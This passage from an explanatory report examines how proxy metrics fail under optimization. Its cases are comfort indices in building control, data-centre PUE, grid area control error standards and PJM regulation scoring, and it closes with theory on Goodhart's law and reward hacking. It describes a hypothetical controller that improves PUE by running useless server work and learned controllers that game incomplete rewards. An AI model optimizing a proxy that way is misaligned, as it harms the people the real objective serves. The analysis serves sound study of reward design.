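When the index predicts "warm" (2), the average vote is therefore about 1, or "slightly warm". The defence explains why individual votes vary so much, but not why the averages are much milder than predicted. Poor estimates of clothing and activity may be partly responsible, because random errors in an input flatten a fitted line. But a controller in a real building would have to rely on similar estimates.

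The index is more accurate near neutral, where a controller would normally aim. At a PMV of 0, the average vote is 0.16, which is close to neutral. Even so, 25 per cent of people in conditions with a neutral PMV rating found them unacceptable, while the PPD formula gives 5 per cent at exact neutrality. Almost 75 per cent of people in conditions with a cool or cold PMV rating found them acceptable. A controller that minimizes PPD may therefore use energy to avoid temperatures that most people would accept, and still leave a quarter of people dissatisfied at its target temperature.

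The PPD formula worked fairly well when Cheung and colleagues replaced the predicted votes with the ones people actually gave. For votes between slightly cool and slightly warm, its result was within about 8 percentage points of the share who found conditions unacceptable, though they acknowledge that finding a room unacceptable is not quite the same as being dissatisfied with it. Most of the error therefore comes from predicting how warm people feel, not from converting that feeling into dissatisfaction.

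### Adaptive and personal models

PMV was least accurate in homes, where it predicted 25 per cent of votes correctly. Cheung and colleagues suggest that people at home have more ways to adapt, such as changing their clothes. Adaptive comfort models account for this by relating the comfortable indoor temperature to the outdoor temperature. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes how a designer can use such a model to move the temperature band, so the controller doesn't have to hold the same range all year.

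Other researchers have tried to correct PMV itself. Fanger and his colleague Jørn Toftum proposed multiplying it by an "expectancy factor" in buildings without air conditioning in warm climates. Cheung and colleagues found a slope of 0.41, which is similar to that factor. Only 19 per cent of the database comes from tropical climates, so the correction may apply more widely. In *Development of an adaptation table*, Li, Rezgui and colleagues (2020) used a subset of the ASHRAE data to develop a table of corrections.

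These methods can predict average comfort more accurately, but people in the same room may still prefer different temperatures. Personal comfort models instead learn each person's preferences from their responses. The controller in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) has a discomfort penalty based on occupants' feedback and how often they intervene, and an energy cost that follows the market price of electricity.

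Measuring discomfort by counting interventions avoids having to guess what people are wearing, but it misses some discomfort, such as when someone puts on a coat instead of changing the thermostat. If people share a room, the designer also has to decide how to combine their preferences, and counting interventions gives more influence to those who intervene most often.

### Power usage effectiveness

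Data centres became a target for energy savings in the mid-2000s. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Warm data centers*, engineers noticed that cooling used half the energy or more, and that operators kept rooms below 20 °C although the hardware worked well at higher temperatures. The industry responded with power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which Uptime Institute's *Beyond PUE* (2023) says the industry group The Green Grid adopted in 2006:

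PUE = total facility energy / energy used by computing equipment

A value of 1 would mean all the energy goes to the computing equipment. The ratio works well when an operator cuts cooling energy and nothing else changes, but it can mislead when the computing equipment's own energy use changes.

| Situation | Computing equipment (kW) | Cooling and other overhead (kW) | Total (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
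| Starting point | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1.30 |
| Warmer air | 1,060 | 260 | 1,320 | 1.245 |
| Idle servers turned off | 800 | 270 | 1,070 | 1.34 |
| Extra servers running useless work | 1,200 | 330 | 1,530 | 1.275 |

In the second row, warmer air saves 40 kW of cooling, but the server fans speed up and draw 60 kW more. PUE counts those fans as computing equipment, so the ratio improves even though total power rises by 20 kW.

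ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives a similar example, in which an operator raises the temperature of the air entering the servers from 79 to 84 °F (26 to 29 °C). Cooling energy falls by 10 per cent, equipment energy rises by 20 per cent, and the total rises by 8 per cent. If cooling is the only overhead, PUE improves from 1.67 to 1.50. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, and 84 °F is above the range that ASHRAE recommends. Within that range, ENERGY STAR still advises operators to run their data centres as warm as their equipment allows.

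Liquid cooling has a similar trade-off for a different reason. Warmer water reduces the energy needed for cooling, but the servers use more because hotter chips leak more current. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) models this trade-off for data centres with water-cooled servers. With evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. The cooling part of PUE kept improving above those temperatures, so an operator who minimized PUE would run the water too warm. Better chip cooling could reduce this conflict in future equipment.

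In the third row of the table, turning off idle servers cuts total power by 230 kW but makes PUE worse, because overhead falls by a smaller proportion than computing energy. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) warns that PUE penalizes savings in computing energy when they don't also reduce cooling. Fixed overhead also raises PUE when demand is low. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) analysed a year of data from the Frontier supercomputer, where PUE ranged from 1.03 to 1.10. Cooling overhead was most noticeable at low load, when pumps and fans still draw fixed power but the machine does relatively little computing.

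A controller that schedules both computing and cooling might therefore improve PUE by giving the servers pointless work, as in the last row.

### Supplementing or replacing the ratio

One alternative counts the fans and power supplies inside servers as overhead. Michael Patterson of Intel and a working group on efficient supercomputing proposed two measures that do this, according to Mission Critical's *Beyond PUE*. IT power usage effectiveness (ITUE) is the energy supplied to the computing equipment divided by the energy that reaches its electronic components. Multiplying ITUE by PUE gives total power usage effectiveness (TUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches those components.

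Suppose 900 of the original 1,000 kW reach the components. TUE starts at 1,300/900 = 1.44 and rises to 1,320/900 = 1.47 with warmer air, correctly showing that efficiency has fallen. But TUE wouldn't solve the problem with liquid cooling, because current that leaks inside a chip still counts as energy delivered to the components. It also wouldn't penalize useless computing. A measure of energy per unit of useful work would account for both, but operators would need to agree on what counts as useful work when one server stores photographs and another trains a language model.

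Contracts make PUE hard to replace. EUDCA, an association of European data centres, says operators and their customers use it as a performance indicator in their agreements, and argues that the calculation should therefore include only factors the operator can determine and commit to. Where customers choose the servers, it is reasonable to object to holding the operator responsible for the servers' fans, but the total energy use still matters to everyone else.

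PUE also leaves out water use. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, evaporative cooling consumed between 0.38 and 2.63 litres for every kilowatt-hour of computing energy, depending on the climate and the water temperature. They propose that standards require data centres to report water use alongside PUE. Saving water doesn't always mean a higher PUE. Dry cooling, which evaporates no water, had the lower PUE in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and temperature they modelled.

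### What DeepMind's controllers minimized

Google DeepMind avoided some of the problems with PUE by using energy itself as the objective. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes its controller for Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the controller used data from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible cooling settings, then chose the ones that would use the least energy within safety limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control, but the objective would be the same in either case.

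*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail a later system, tested at two occupied sites, a university and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy used by the chiller plant, which produces cold water for the buildings. It included no comfort penalty. Instead, the controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as water temperatures.

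At each step, the controller considered about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints. Neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each combination. The controller discarded those likely to break a constraint and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after allowing for uncertainty. Sometimes it tried another option to gather data.

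Luo and colleagues alternated daily between this controller and a conventional one for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each switch. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It saved less in hot weather and at high demand, and the tests took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, so savings in the hottest months could be smaller.

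Because the reward counted the whole plant's energy, the controller could find savings it would have missed with a narrower objective. For example, it sometimes ran the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. But the reward excluded the fans that move cooled air around the buildings. Warmer water can save energy in the chillers but make those fans work harder, just as warmer air in a data centre can save cooling energy but make the server fans work harder. The reward did not penalize this extra fan energy, though the constraints may have limited it.

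Luo and colleagues report that the constraints were difficult to write. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every rule in advance, and the team struggled to get them to put a numerical penalty on small violations. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permitted action, and other limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

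The new controller met the managers' constraints about as often as the old one, and Luo and colleagues conclude from this that occupants stayed as comfortable as before. The similar rate is good evidence that the new controller didn't save energy by ignoring the constraints. Whether occupants were comfortable depends on how well those constraints represented their needs, and the ASHRAE votes show how much even an index with six inputs can differ from what people feel.

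## Power grids: measuring how well an area balances supply and demand

Every generator and customer connected to a power grid affects its frequency, so grid operators need another measure to isolate one area's contribution. From 1997 to 2016, North American operators were judged partly by a version of this measure that ignored frequency. To comply, they sometimes had to push frequency further from its target.

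### Frequency and area control error

Grid operators in North America aim to keep frequency at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles per second. The large generators on each grid spin in step. If power stations supply more than customers use, the generators speed up and frequency rises. If they supply less, the generators slow down and frequency falls. In steady conditions frequency is the same across a connected grid, so one reading shows whether the whole grid has too much power or too little.

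Frequency doesn't show which area is responsible for an imbalance. The Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the continent east of the Rockies, contains many balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in their own areas. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, compares them to water utilities joined by pipes, with the water level representing frequency. If a pump fails, the level falls for all of them, so a utility that watched only the level couldn't tell its own shortage from a neighbour's. Texas and Quebec each have a single balancing authority, so they can control their grids by frequency alone.

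Elsewhere, each area calculates its area control error, or ACE, at least every six seconds. ACE is the power an area exports beyond what it agreed to, adjusted for the help it owes the grid when frequency is off target. Without a small correction for faulty meters, the formula is:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

NI_A is the actual net interchange (power flowing out of the area minus power flowing in), and NI_S is the scheduled amount. F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that sets how much support the area is expected to provide when frequency deviates from schedule. It is given in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. A negative ACE means the area is generating too little.

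The bias term stops an area's control system from cutting generation that a neighbouring area needs. Suppose a power station fails in a neighbouring area and frequency drops by 0.05 Hz. In an area with B = −50, generators respond automatically and exports rise 25 MW above schedule. The bias term is −10 × (−50) × (−0.05) = −25, so ACE is zero and the control system does not reduce the extra output. If the system used only interchange, it would register a surplus of 25 MW and cut generation during a shortage.

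Now suppose the frequency is 60.02 Hz and the same area exports 70 MW less than scheduled:

ACE = −70 − 10 × (−50) × 0.02 = −70 + 10 = −60 MW

The area is short of power, but the grid as a whole has too much, so the area's shortfall is helping to lower a frequency that is too high. If the area's operators raised generation by 60 MW to bring ACE to zero, they would push the frequency higher.

### Three standards for the same error

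NERC has used three standards to decide how much ACE is acceptable. CPS stands for Control Performance Standard.

| Standard | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| CPS1 | ACE multiplied by the frequency error, using one-minute averages | A score of at least 100 per cent over the latest 12 months |
| CPS2 (retired) | Average ACE over each ten-minute period, compared with a fixed limit | Within the limit in at least 90 per cent of the periods each month |
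| Balancing Authority ACE Limit | Average ACE each minute, compared with a limit that tightens as frequency moves away from its target | Never beyond the limit for more than 30 minutes in a row |

NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, the standard that contains CPS1 and the ACE Limit, gives this formula for CPS1:

CF = [ACE/(−10B)] × (F_A − F_S)/ε₁²

CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100%

CF, the compliance factor, is calculated each minute and averaged over the year. ε₁ is the target for the typical size of the grid's frequency error, 0.018 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection. An area scores 200 per cent in any minute when its ACE is zero or frequency is exactly on target. It scores less when its ACE increases the frequency error, and more when its ACE reduces it.

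The areas' results add up to a result for the whole grid. One area's exports are another's imports, so the interchange terms cancel when all the ACEs are added together:

Σ ACE = −10(ΣB)(F_A − F_S)

Multiplying both sides by the frequency error and averaging over a year shows that if every area's CF averages 1 or less (the 100 per cent pass mark), the average squared frequency error can't exceed ε₁². This assumes that the bias settings stay constant and that neighbours agree on their schedules and meter readings. Few proxies used for traffic or buildings are tied this closely to their goal.

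The table applies the standards to the −60 MW example and two variations. CPS2's fixed limit differed between areas, and here it is 50 MW. In each row, conditions last for ten minutes.

| Frequency (Hz) | ACE (MW) | Fixed 50 MW limit | CPS1 for each minute | Balancing Authority ACE Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.02 | −60 | Exceeded | 941% | No lower limit applies |
| 59.98 | −80 | Exceeded | −788% | −73 MW, exceeded |
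| 59.946 | −40 | Met | −1,133% | −27 MW, exceeded |

In the 59.98 Hz case, exports are again 70 MW below schedule, but now the whole grid is short of power and the shortfall makes this worse. CPS2 gives the same result as in the 60.02 Hz case, where the shortfall helps, so it could fail an area that was helping the grid. At 59.946 Hz, the area should export 27 MW more than scheduled but exports 13 MW less. It still stays inside the fixed limit, so CPS2 could also pass an area that was doing harm.

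The ACE Limit uses the same product of ACE and frequency error as CPS1:

limit = −10B × (3ε₁)²/(F_A − F_S)

When frequency is low, this gives a lower limit for ACE, and a high ACE is allowed because it helps raise the frequency. When frequency is high, only an upper limit applies. An area crosses its limit when its CPS1 score for that minute falls below −700 per cent. In two of the rows, the area is beyond its limit for ten minutes, which is not yet a violation because the standard gives operators 30 minutes to correct the problem.

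### Why NERC retired CPS2

CPS2, like the 1973 rule it descended from, limited the ten-minute average of ACE. NERC acknowledges in its *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Standard Background Document* (2012) that CPS2 often led areas to move their ACE in the opposite direction from the one that would help frequency. In Pan and colleagues' terms for faulty rewards, CPS2 was an ontological error because it measured the size of the imbalance instead of its effect on frequency.

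It had two other faults. An area that was 200 MW short for five minutes and 200 MW over for the next five averaged zero, so it appeared balanced. And because areas had to comply only 90 per cent of the time, they could spend 72 hours a month outside the limit by any amount.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, approved the replacement in April 2015, and it took effect in July 2016. Some companies had objected. CPS2 also restrained unscheduled flows of power between areas, which can overload transmission lines, whereas the new limit is very loose when frequency is near 60 Hz and does not apply at exactly 60 Hz. In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −1,000 MW per 0.1 Hz can have an ACE of up to 540 MW at 60.054 Hz but up to 1,620 MW at 60.018 Hz.

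Powerex, an electricity trading company, argued that areas with commercial interests could deliberately rely on their neighbours to balance their systems, crowding out customers who had paid to use the lines. FERC (2015) found no evidence in the record that anyone had done this during a field trial of the limit. In response to the wider concern, NERC said that lines can also exceed their operating limits when ACE is zero. But fewer than 20 per cent of the balancing authorities in the Eastern Interconnection had taken part in the trial, and its results did not rule out a link between large swings in ACE and unscheduled flows. FERC therefore ordered NERC to analyse the first two years of data under the new standard.

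The objectors were right that a frequency measure can't protect transmission lines, since a line can overload even when frequency is perfect. Grid operators already address this risk by limiting flows on the lines directly. The risk is a weak reason to keep CPS2, which measured neither frequency nor the condition of any particular line.

CPS1 is better but still misses some poor control. NERC describes an area with no customers of its own that sells 100 MW for an hour. It generates 200 MW for half an hour and nothing for the other half. If frequency varies normally, the area helps frequency about half the time and harms it the other half, and scores about 160 per cent. It would probably pass the ACE Limit too, because neither error lasts more than 30 minutes. Good minutes also offset bad ones in the yearly average, so one minute at 941 per cent makes up for about eight minutes at zero.

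The pass mark was also a compromise. NERC set ε₁ at about 1.6 times the usual frequency error at the time, so a typical area scores around 160 per cent (2 − 1/1.6² = 1.61). In the Eastern Interconnection the usual error was about 0.010 Hz, and NERC explains that a target of that size would have put half the balancing authorities out of compliance on the first day. The standard prevents frequency control from getting much worse but gives a typical area no reason to improve.

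### Paying for regulation in PJM

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, has to keep its ACE within these standards. It pays power plants, batteries and some large electricity users to adjust their output or consumption every few seconds in response to a signal. Grid operators call this service "regulation."

In 2011, FERC's Order 755 changed how grid operators pay for frequency regulation. Until then they had paid mainly for the capacity a plant set aside, so a battery that responded within seconds could earn no more than a steam plant that responded slowly. The order required a second payment based on how much a plant actually adjusted its output, taking into account how accurately it followed the operator's signal.

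PJM introduced performance-based payment in 2012, with separate signals for slow and fast equipment. *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM* (Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues, 2026) describes how PJM produced the two signals. PJM's controller first calculated a correction for ACE. A low-pass filter removed quick fluctuations from the correction to produce the slow signal, RegA, for conventional plants. A high-pass filter removed lasting changes from the same correction to produce the fast signal, RegD, for batteries and other flexible equipment.

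PJM bought slow and fast regulation to meet a single requirement, so it needed an exchange rate between them, called the marginal benefits factor. Suppose PJM needs 700 MW and counts each fast megawatt as two slow ones. It can meet the requirement with 500 MW of slow regulation and 100 MW of fast. If a fast megawatt is worth only one slow megawatt in that mix, PJM has the equivalent of 600 MW and doesn't know it is short. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work for PJM, say that its use of the factor in purchasing and payment had caused regulatory problems.

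PJM also gave each unit a performance score with three components. Accuracy measured how closely the pattern of the unit's output matched the signal, delay measured how far the output lagged, and precision measured the size of the remaining difference between the two. PJM multiplied a unit's megawatts by its score before paying for them, so 10 MW with a score of 0.9 earned as much as 9 MW with a perfect score.

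### Following a signal that doesn't help

A battery can follow its signal perfectly without helping the grid if the signal is wrong. PJM's original fast signal was energy-neutral, meaning batteries that followed it charged about as much as they discharged over roughly 15 minutes. This kept them from running empty or filling up. It also worked for the grid as long as imbalances reversed every few minutes, or slower plants took over when they didn't.

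Suppose PJM's area control error (ACE) would stay at −100 MW for 15 minutes without a battery. PJM signals a 10 MW battery to discharge at full power for the first seven and a half minutes, which improves ACE to −90 MW. PJM then signals it to charge at 10 MW for the remaining seven and a half minutes to return the energy, which worsens ACE to −110 MW. The battery gets a perfect score because it followed every instruction, yet ACE still averages −100 MW, the same as without the battery. If the owner had left the battery idle for the second half, ACE would have averaged −95 MW, but the score would have been lower.

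The score depends on the difference between the battery's output and the signal. To find out whether the signal is useful, PJM has to compare it with ACE. That comparison isn't quite enough, because a signal that brings ACE towards zero can push frequency the wrong way, as in the −60 MW example. Raising the performance score can't correct either problem, since a more accurate battery also follows a bad signal more closely.

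PJM concluded that the fast signal sometimes worked against its control of ACE, and changed the signal in January 2017. The new signal returned energy over about 30 minutes instead of 15, and only when slower plants had spare capacity to cover for the batteries. That April, the Energy Storage Association and two storage developers complained to FERC. They argued that PJM had made the change without FERC's approval, and that batteries built for the old signal now had to charge or discharge for longer, which wore them out faster and reduced their earnings.

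PJM and the battery owners could both be right, PJM about the signal and the owners about the cost. Investors had sized their batteries to score well on PJM's earlier instructions, so a correction that made the instructions more useful also made the batteries less suitable for following them. A designer who corrects a simulated reward can retrain the controller, but a battery owner may have to buy more storage when the signal changes.

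### The redesign from 2025

When PJM began to redesign the market, Modo Energy (2025), an industry analysis firm, still listed energy neutrality among the long-standing problems. FERC had accepted the plan in June 2024. On 1 October 2025, PJM replaced the two signals with one that every unit follows, which removed the need for an exchange rate. PJM expected that equipment that had followed the fast signal could follow the new one. The score now measures only precision.

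Scores rose sharply. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, gives the percentage of precision scores between 91 and 100 for each type of unit.

| Type of unit | Slow signal, January–September 2025 | Fast signal, January–September 2025 | Single signal, October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 31.7 | 52.7 | 89.0 |
| Demand response | 23.2 | 50.4 | 82.3 |
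| Diesel | 48.8 | 10.9 | 75.8 |
| Hydro | 30.4 | – | 56.0 |
| Steam | 13.7 | – | 54.8 |
| Combustion turbine | 16.1 | 4.1 | 45.7 |

PJM changed the signal and the formula for precision on the same day, so the rise in batteries' precision scores could come from an easier signal, a more generous formula or better control. The new formula divides errors by a figure that includes the amount of regulation assigned to the unit, and Monitoring Analytics notes that this favours larger units.

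Like the scores, prices don't show whether PJM's ACE became smaller or more helpful to frequency. The average price of regulation in October was 202 per cent higher than in the first nine months of the year, largely because of a software error. PJM's market software wrongly assumed that a plant providing regulation in one half-hour could not change its output in the next, so it often dropped coal and gas plants after a single half-hour. Daily prices averaged 166 dollars per megawatt until PJM corrected the error on 23 October, and 77 dollars for the rest of the month. In November and December, total payments were still 51 and 57 per cent above the earlier average. Monitoring Analytics had expected some increase, because the new prices include more of what plants give up by not selling energy.

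In the next phase, PJM will buy upward and downward regulation separately. It had planned to start in October 2026, but PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 2* (2026) gives a new date of 1 December, which FERC has approved. At present, a unit must have equal room to raise and lower its output, so a hydro plant running at full output can't offer any regulation, though it could easily reduce its output when the grid has too much power.

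Bhattacharjee and colleagues simulated this change for one week in each season of 2024. The average size of PJM's ACE fell from 175 to 140 MW in the spring week, from 240 to 217 MW in the summer week, and by about a fifth in the autumn and winter weeks. Cheaper plants, including hydro, provided more of the downward regulation. The simulation assumed that forecasts of demand and renewable output were perfect and that plants offered their power at cost, so the real gains may differ.

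Bhattacharjee and colleagues also judged the two simulated designs partly by CPS2, ten years after its retirement. The number of ten-minute periods outside the fixed limit fell from 16 to 0 in spring, but only from 203 to 202 in summer, when both designs were within the limit about 80 per cent of the time. Some of those periods may have been harmless, because CPS2 ignores whether an error helps or hurts the rest of the grid. The average size of ACE has the same weakness. It counts 100 MW of surplus equally whether the rest of the grid is short of power or has too much. The researchers took the frequency part of ACE from PJM's records for the same days, so they had most of what they needed to calculate the newer limit, which would have separated the errors that hurt the grid from those that helped it.

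## Why a measure that tracks the goal can fail once it is optimized

Each of the seven cases uses a number as a proxy for an outcome, but the numbers leave out different things. In the table, "constructed" means a worked example with invented figures.

| Case | Intended outcome | Proxy | What the proxy loses | Who or what optimizes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | Short trips for everyone | Average speed | A person: the driver stopped on the ramp | Learning controller | Simulation |
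| Signal timing | Short travel times | Queue length near the junction | A region: cars queuing beyond the detectors | Learning controller | Constructed |
| Whose delay counts | Short, fair waits | Delay to vehicles | People: bus passengers, and pedestrians whom sensors can't count | Learning controllers, traffic engineers | Simulation; field record for level of service |
| Rewards for self-driving cars | Safe, useful trips | Points for progress minus a crash penalty | The real cost of a crash | Learning controller | Calculation from published formulas |
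| Driving benchmarks | Good driving | PDM Score | Driving direction, differences inside the comfort limits, the effect of execution | Planners in training | Simulation |
| Heating and cooling | Comfort at low energy use | Temperature band; power usage effectiveness | Differences inside the band; savings in computing energy | Learning controllers; data-centre operators | Constructed, plus field surveys of comfort |
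| Power grids | Stable frequency | Ten-minute average of area control error | Whether an imbalance helps the grid, and swings within the ten minutes | Grid operators | Field record and constructed |

Unlike the crash penalties, which were wrong from the start, most of the other proxies track the intended outcome until a person or a program tries hard to improve the number.

A learning controller is optimized only for the number it trains on, whereas grid operators and data-centre managers know what their metric is for and have other reasons to act. Managers could improve a data centre's power usage effectiveness by running useless servers, but they would have to pay for the electricity, which may be why that example remains hypothetical.

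Knowing a measure's purpose doesn't always help. Under the retired ten-minute standard, operators sometimes had to correct an imbalance that was helping the grid. Institutions also find it harder to change course, as in PJM's dispute with battery owners.

Simulations and field records also provide different evidence. In a simulation, researchers can change only the reward and observe the effect, but they often chose the faulty proxy in order to study it. Field records cover metrics that people used in practice, but nobody has run the same grid under two standards at the same time, so it is hard to say how much harm a metric did.

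In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail when people select for it:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks a favourable error. When researchers keep the best of ten trained controllers, part of its lead is luck.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. Average speed stops tracking travel time when a car parks on a ramp.
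- Causal: the proxy and the goal have moved together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A battery that follows PJM's signal more closely doesn't help the grid if the signal is wrong.
- Adversarial: someone with a different aim exploits the measure. A company could raise its miles per disengagement by testing on easier roads.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims, so it mainly concerns institutions. The other three can affect a controller that only optimizes its reward.

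### Attributes that compete for the same resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits the possible combinations, so raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. The incomplete objective, or proxy, rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The machine maximizes the proxy by whatever method.

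If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Suppose a signal on a shopping street has 100 seconds of green time per cycle to divide between vehicles and pedestrians. Each extra second benefits either group, but less than the one before. Let the total value be √v + √p, where v is the vehicles' time and p the pedestrians'. The objective counts only v.

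| Vehicles (s) | Pedestrians (s) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If vehicles start with 20 of the signal's 100 seconds, moving the first 30 seconds to them raises the total value. Each second moved after that lowers it, while the controller's score keeps rising. A designer who checked the results early would conclude that the objective worked.

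The outcome depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If a rule guarantees pedestrians 30 seconds, the controller stops at 70 and 30, where the total is 13.8 and people are better off overall than at the start. If the guarantee is below 20 seconds, the total ends lower than it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes this. For any given level of total value, the theorem's condition is that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimizing the proxy ends at or below that level. By the same theorem, if the condition does not hold, some incomplete proxies escape the guaranteed loss.

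Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, and an increase always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.

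### Which systems fit the model

The highway merge is a good example because cars on the highway and the ramp compete for the same stretch of road, a driver waiting on the ramp has little effect on average speed, and nothing limits how long that driver can wait.

If engineers set a hard limit on an attribute that the measure omits, optimization still pushes the attribute to that limit, but the limit may be acceptable, as with the lowest temperature in a comfortable range.

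But a limit has to apply to the right quantity. A minimum green time gives pedestrians long enough to cross once their phase starts, but it doesn't limit how long they wait for it. In the simulation where pedestrians waited an average of 14 minutes, they needed a limit on waiting time.

Several of the other cases fail for different reasons. The model assumes that the proxy improves whenever one of its attributes does, but power usage effectiveness can get worse when an operator turns off idle servers. The faulty crash rewards include both progress and crashes, so the problem is how they weight the two. On the driving benchmark, a planner gained almost nothing by moving to the wrong side of the road. The score did not depend on direction, so planners could drift there without any competition for resources.

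Many real systems also have slack. A poorly timed signal wastes green time, so a better controller can shorten waits for both drivers and pedestrians, as the queue reward did in Greater Manchester. Optimizing an incomplete proxy can therefore improve outcomes for a long time. The theorem describes what happens once the controller has used up these easy improvements.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to have the machine keep every omitted attribute at its present level. The machine then can't do harm, because any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the signal example, though, this would leave pedestrians with 80 seconds and vehicles with 20, so nothing would improve. An attribute is also difficult to hold constant if nobody has thought to list it.

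The alternative is to change the objective as conditions change. When vehicles get 20 seconds and pedestrians get 80, an extra second is worth twice as much to vehicles, so an objective that counts only vehicles is useful for now. At 50 seconds each, an extra second is worth the same to both, and the designer should stop optimizing or switch objectives. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes little between reviews. Jang and colleagues revised their reward for highway cars in a similar way, though they could make their mistakes in a simulator.

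### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that would be safe under any amount of optimization. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, even if some policies tie on one reward and not on the other.

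A measure can fail when optimized even if it disagrees with the goal on only one comparison. In the earlier example of a junction with cars, a bus and three pedestrians, vehicle delay and person delay agree on five of the six comparisons between the four timings. They disagree only about whether the cars or the bus should go first. Because those are the two best timings by either measure, minimizing vehicle delay leads to 1,210 seconds of person delay when 330 was possible. If the junction had no timing that put the bus first, the two measures would rank the remaining three identically and would be unhackable.

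Whether a proxy is safe depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies with some variety in it. Such a proxy scores some policies equally when the true reward doesn't, but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. No such proxy exists over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total.

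A proxy that tracks the true reward can still favor a worse policy because of the way rewards add up. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action in each state multiplied by how often the policy takes it, with later steps discounted. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 for every second that a driver or a pedestrian waits, while the proxy subtracts 1 for drivers and 0.9 for pedestrians. A change that cuts drivers' waits by 95 seconds and adds 100 seconds to pedestrians' waits raises the proxy by 95 − 90 = 5 but lowers the true reward by 5.

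Some exchange of this kind exists whenever two rewards value things at different rates. A controller with a few fixed timings may be unable to make it, but stochastic policies can shift the counts by small amounts in every direction the system allows, so at least one pair of them makes the exchange. Restricting the choice to policies that already score well, or that act almost predictably, doesn't rule out the exchange, because those sets still allow small shifts.

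The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward, but the case where two rewards rank all policies identically is more useful to designers. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking because it changes every policy's score by the same amount. Total queue length and travel time also rank policies identically under the conditions of Zheng and colleagues' proof. A proxy can therefore be perfectly safe, but only if it is equivalent to the true objective.

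Most proxies do not meet this standard, but many still work. In the example with a weight of 0.9, the harmful exchange adds five seconds of waiting to a change that affects almost 200, and a city might never notice. The definition treats this the same as a car that parks on a ramp permanently. It also counts policies with a low proxy and a high true reward, even though an optimizer is unlikely to find them.

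Even if a harmful policy exists, training may not reach it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the reference objective fell with five of the nine faulty rewards, although all nine were probably hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest that later work estimate how likely training is to reach the policies on which two rewards disagree. Their theorem shows that an imperfect reward alone can't guarantee against hacking. To get that guarantee, designers have to restrict the policies or limit the optimization.

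### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a definition that sits closer to how designers choose a proxy. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and considers the states and actions that this policy produces. Over those, the proxy reward P must be positively correlated with the reference reward R:

r = E[(P − P̄)/σ_P × (R − R̄)/σ_R] > 0

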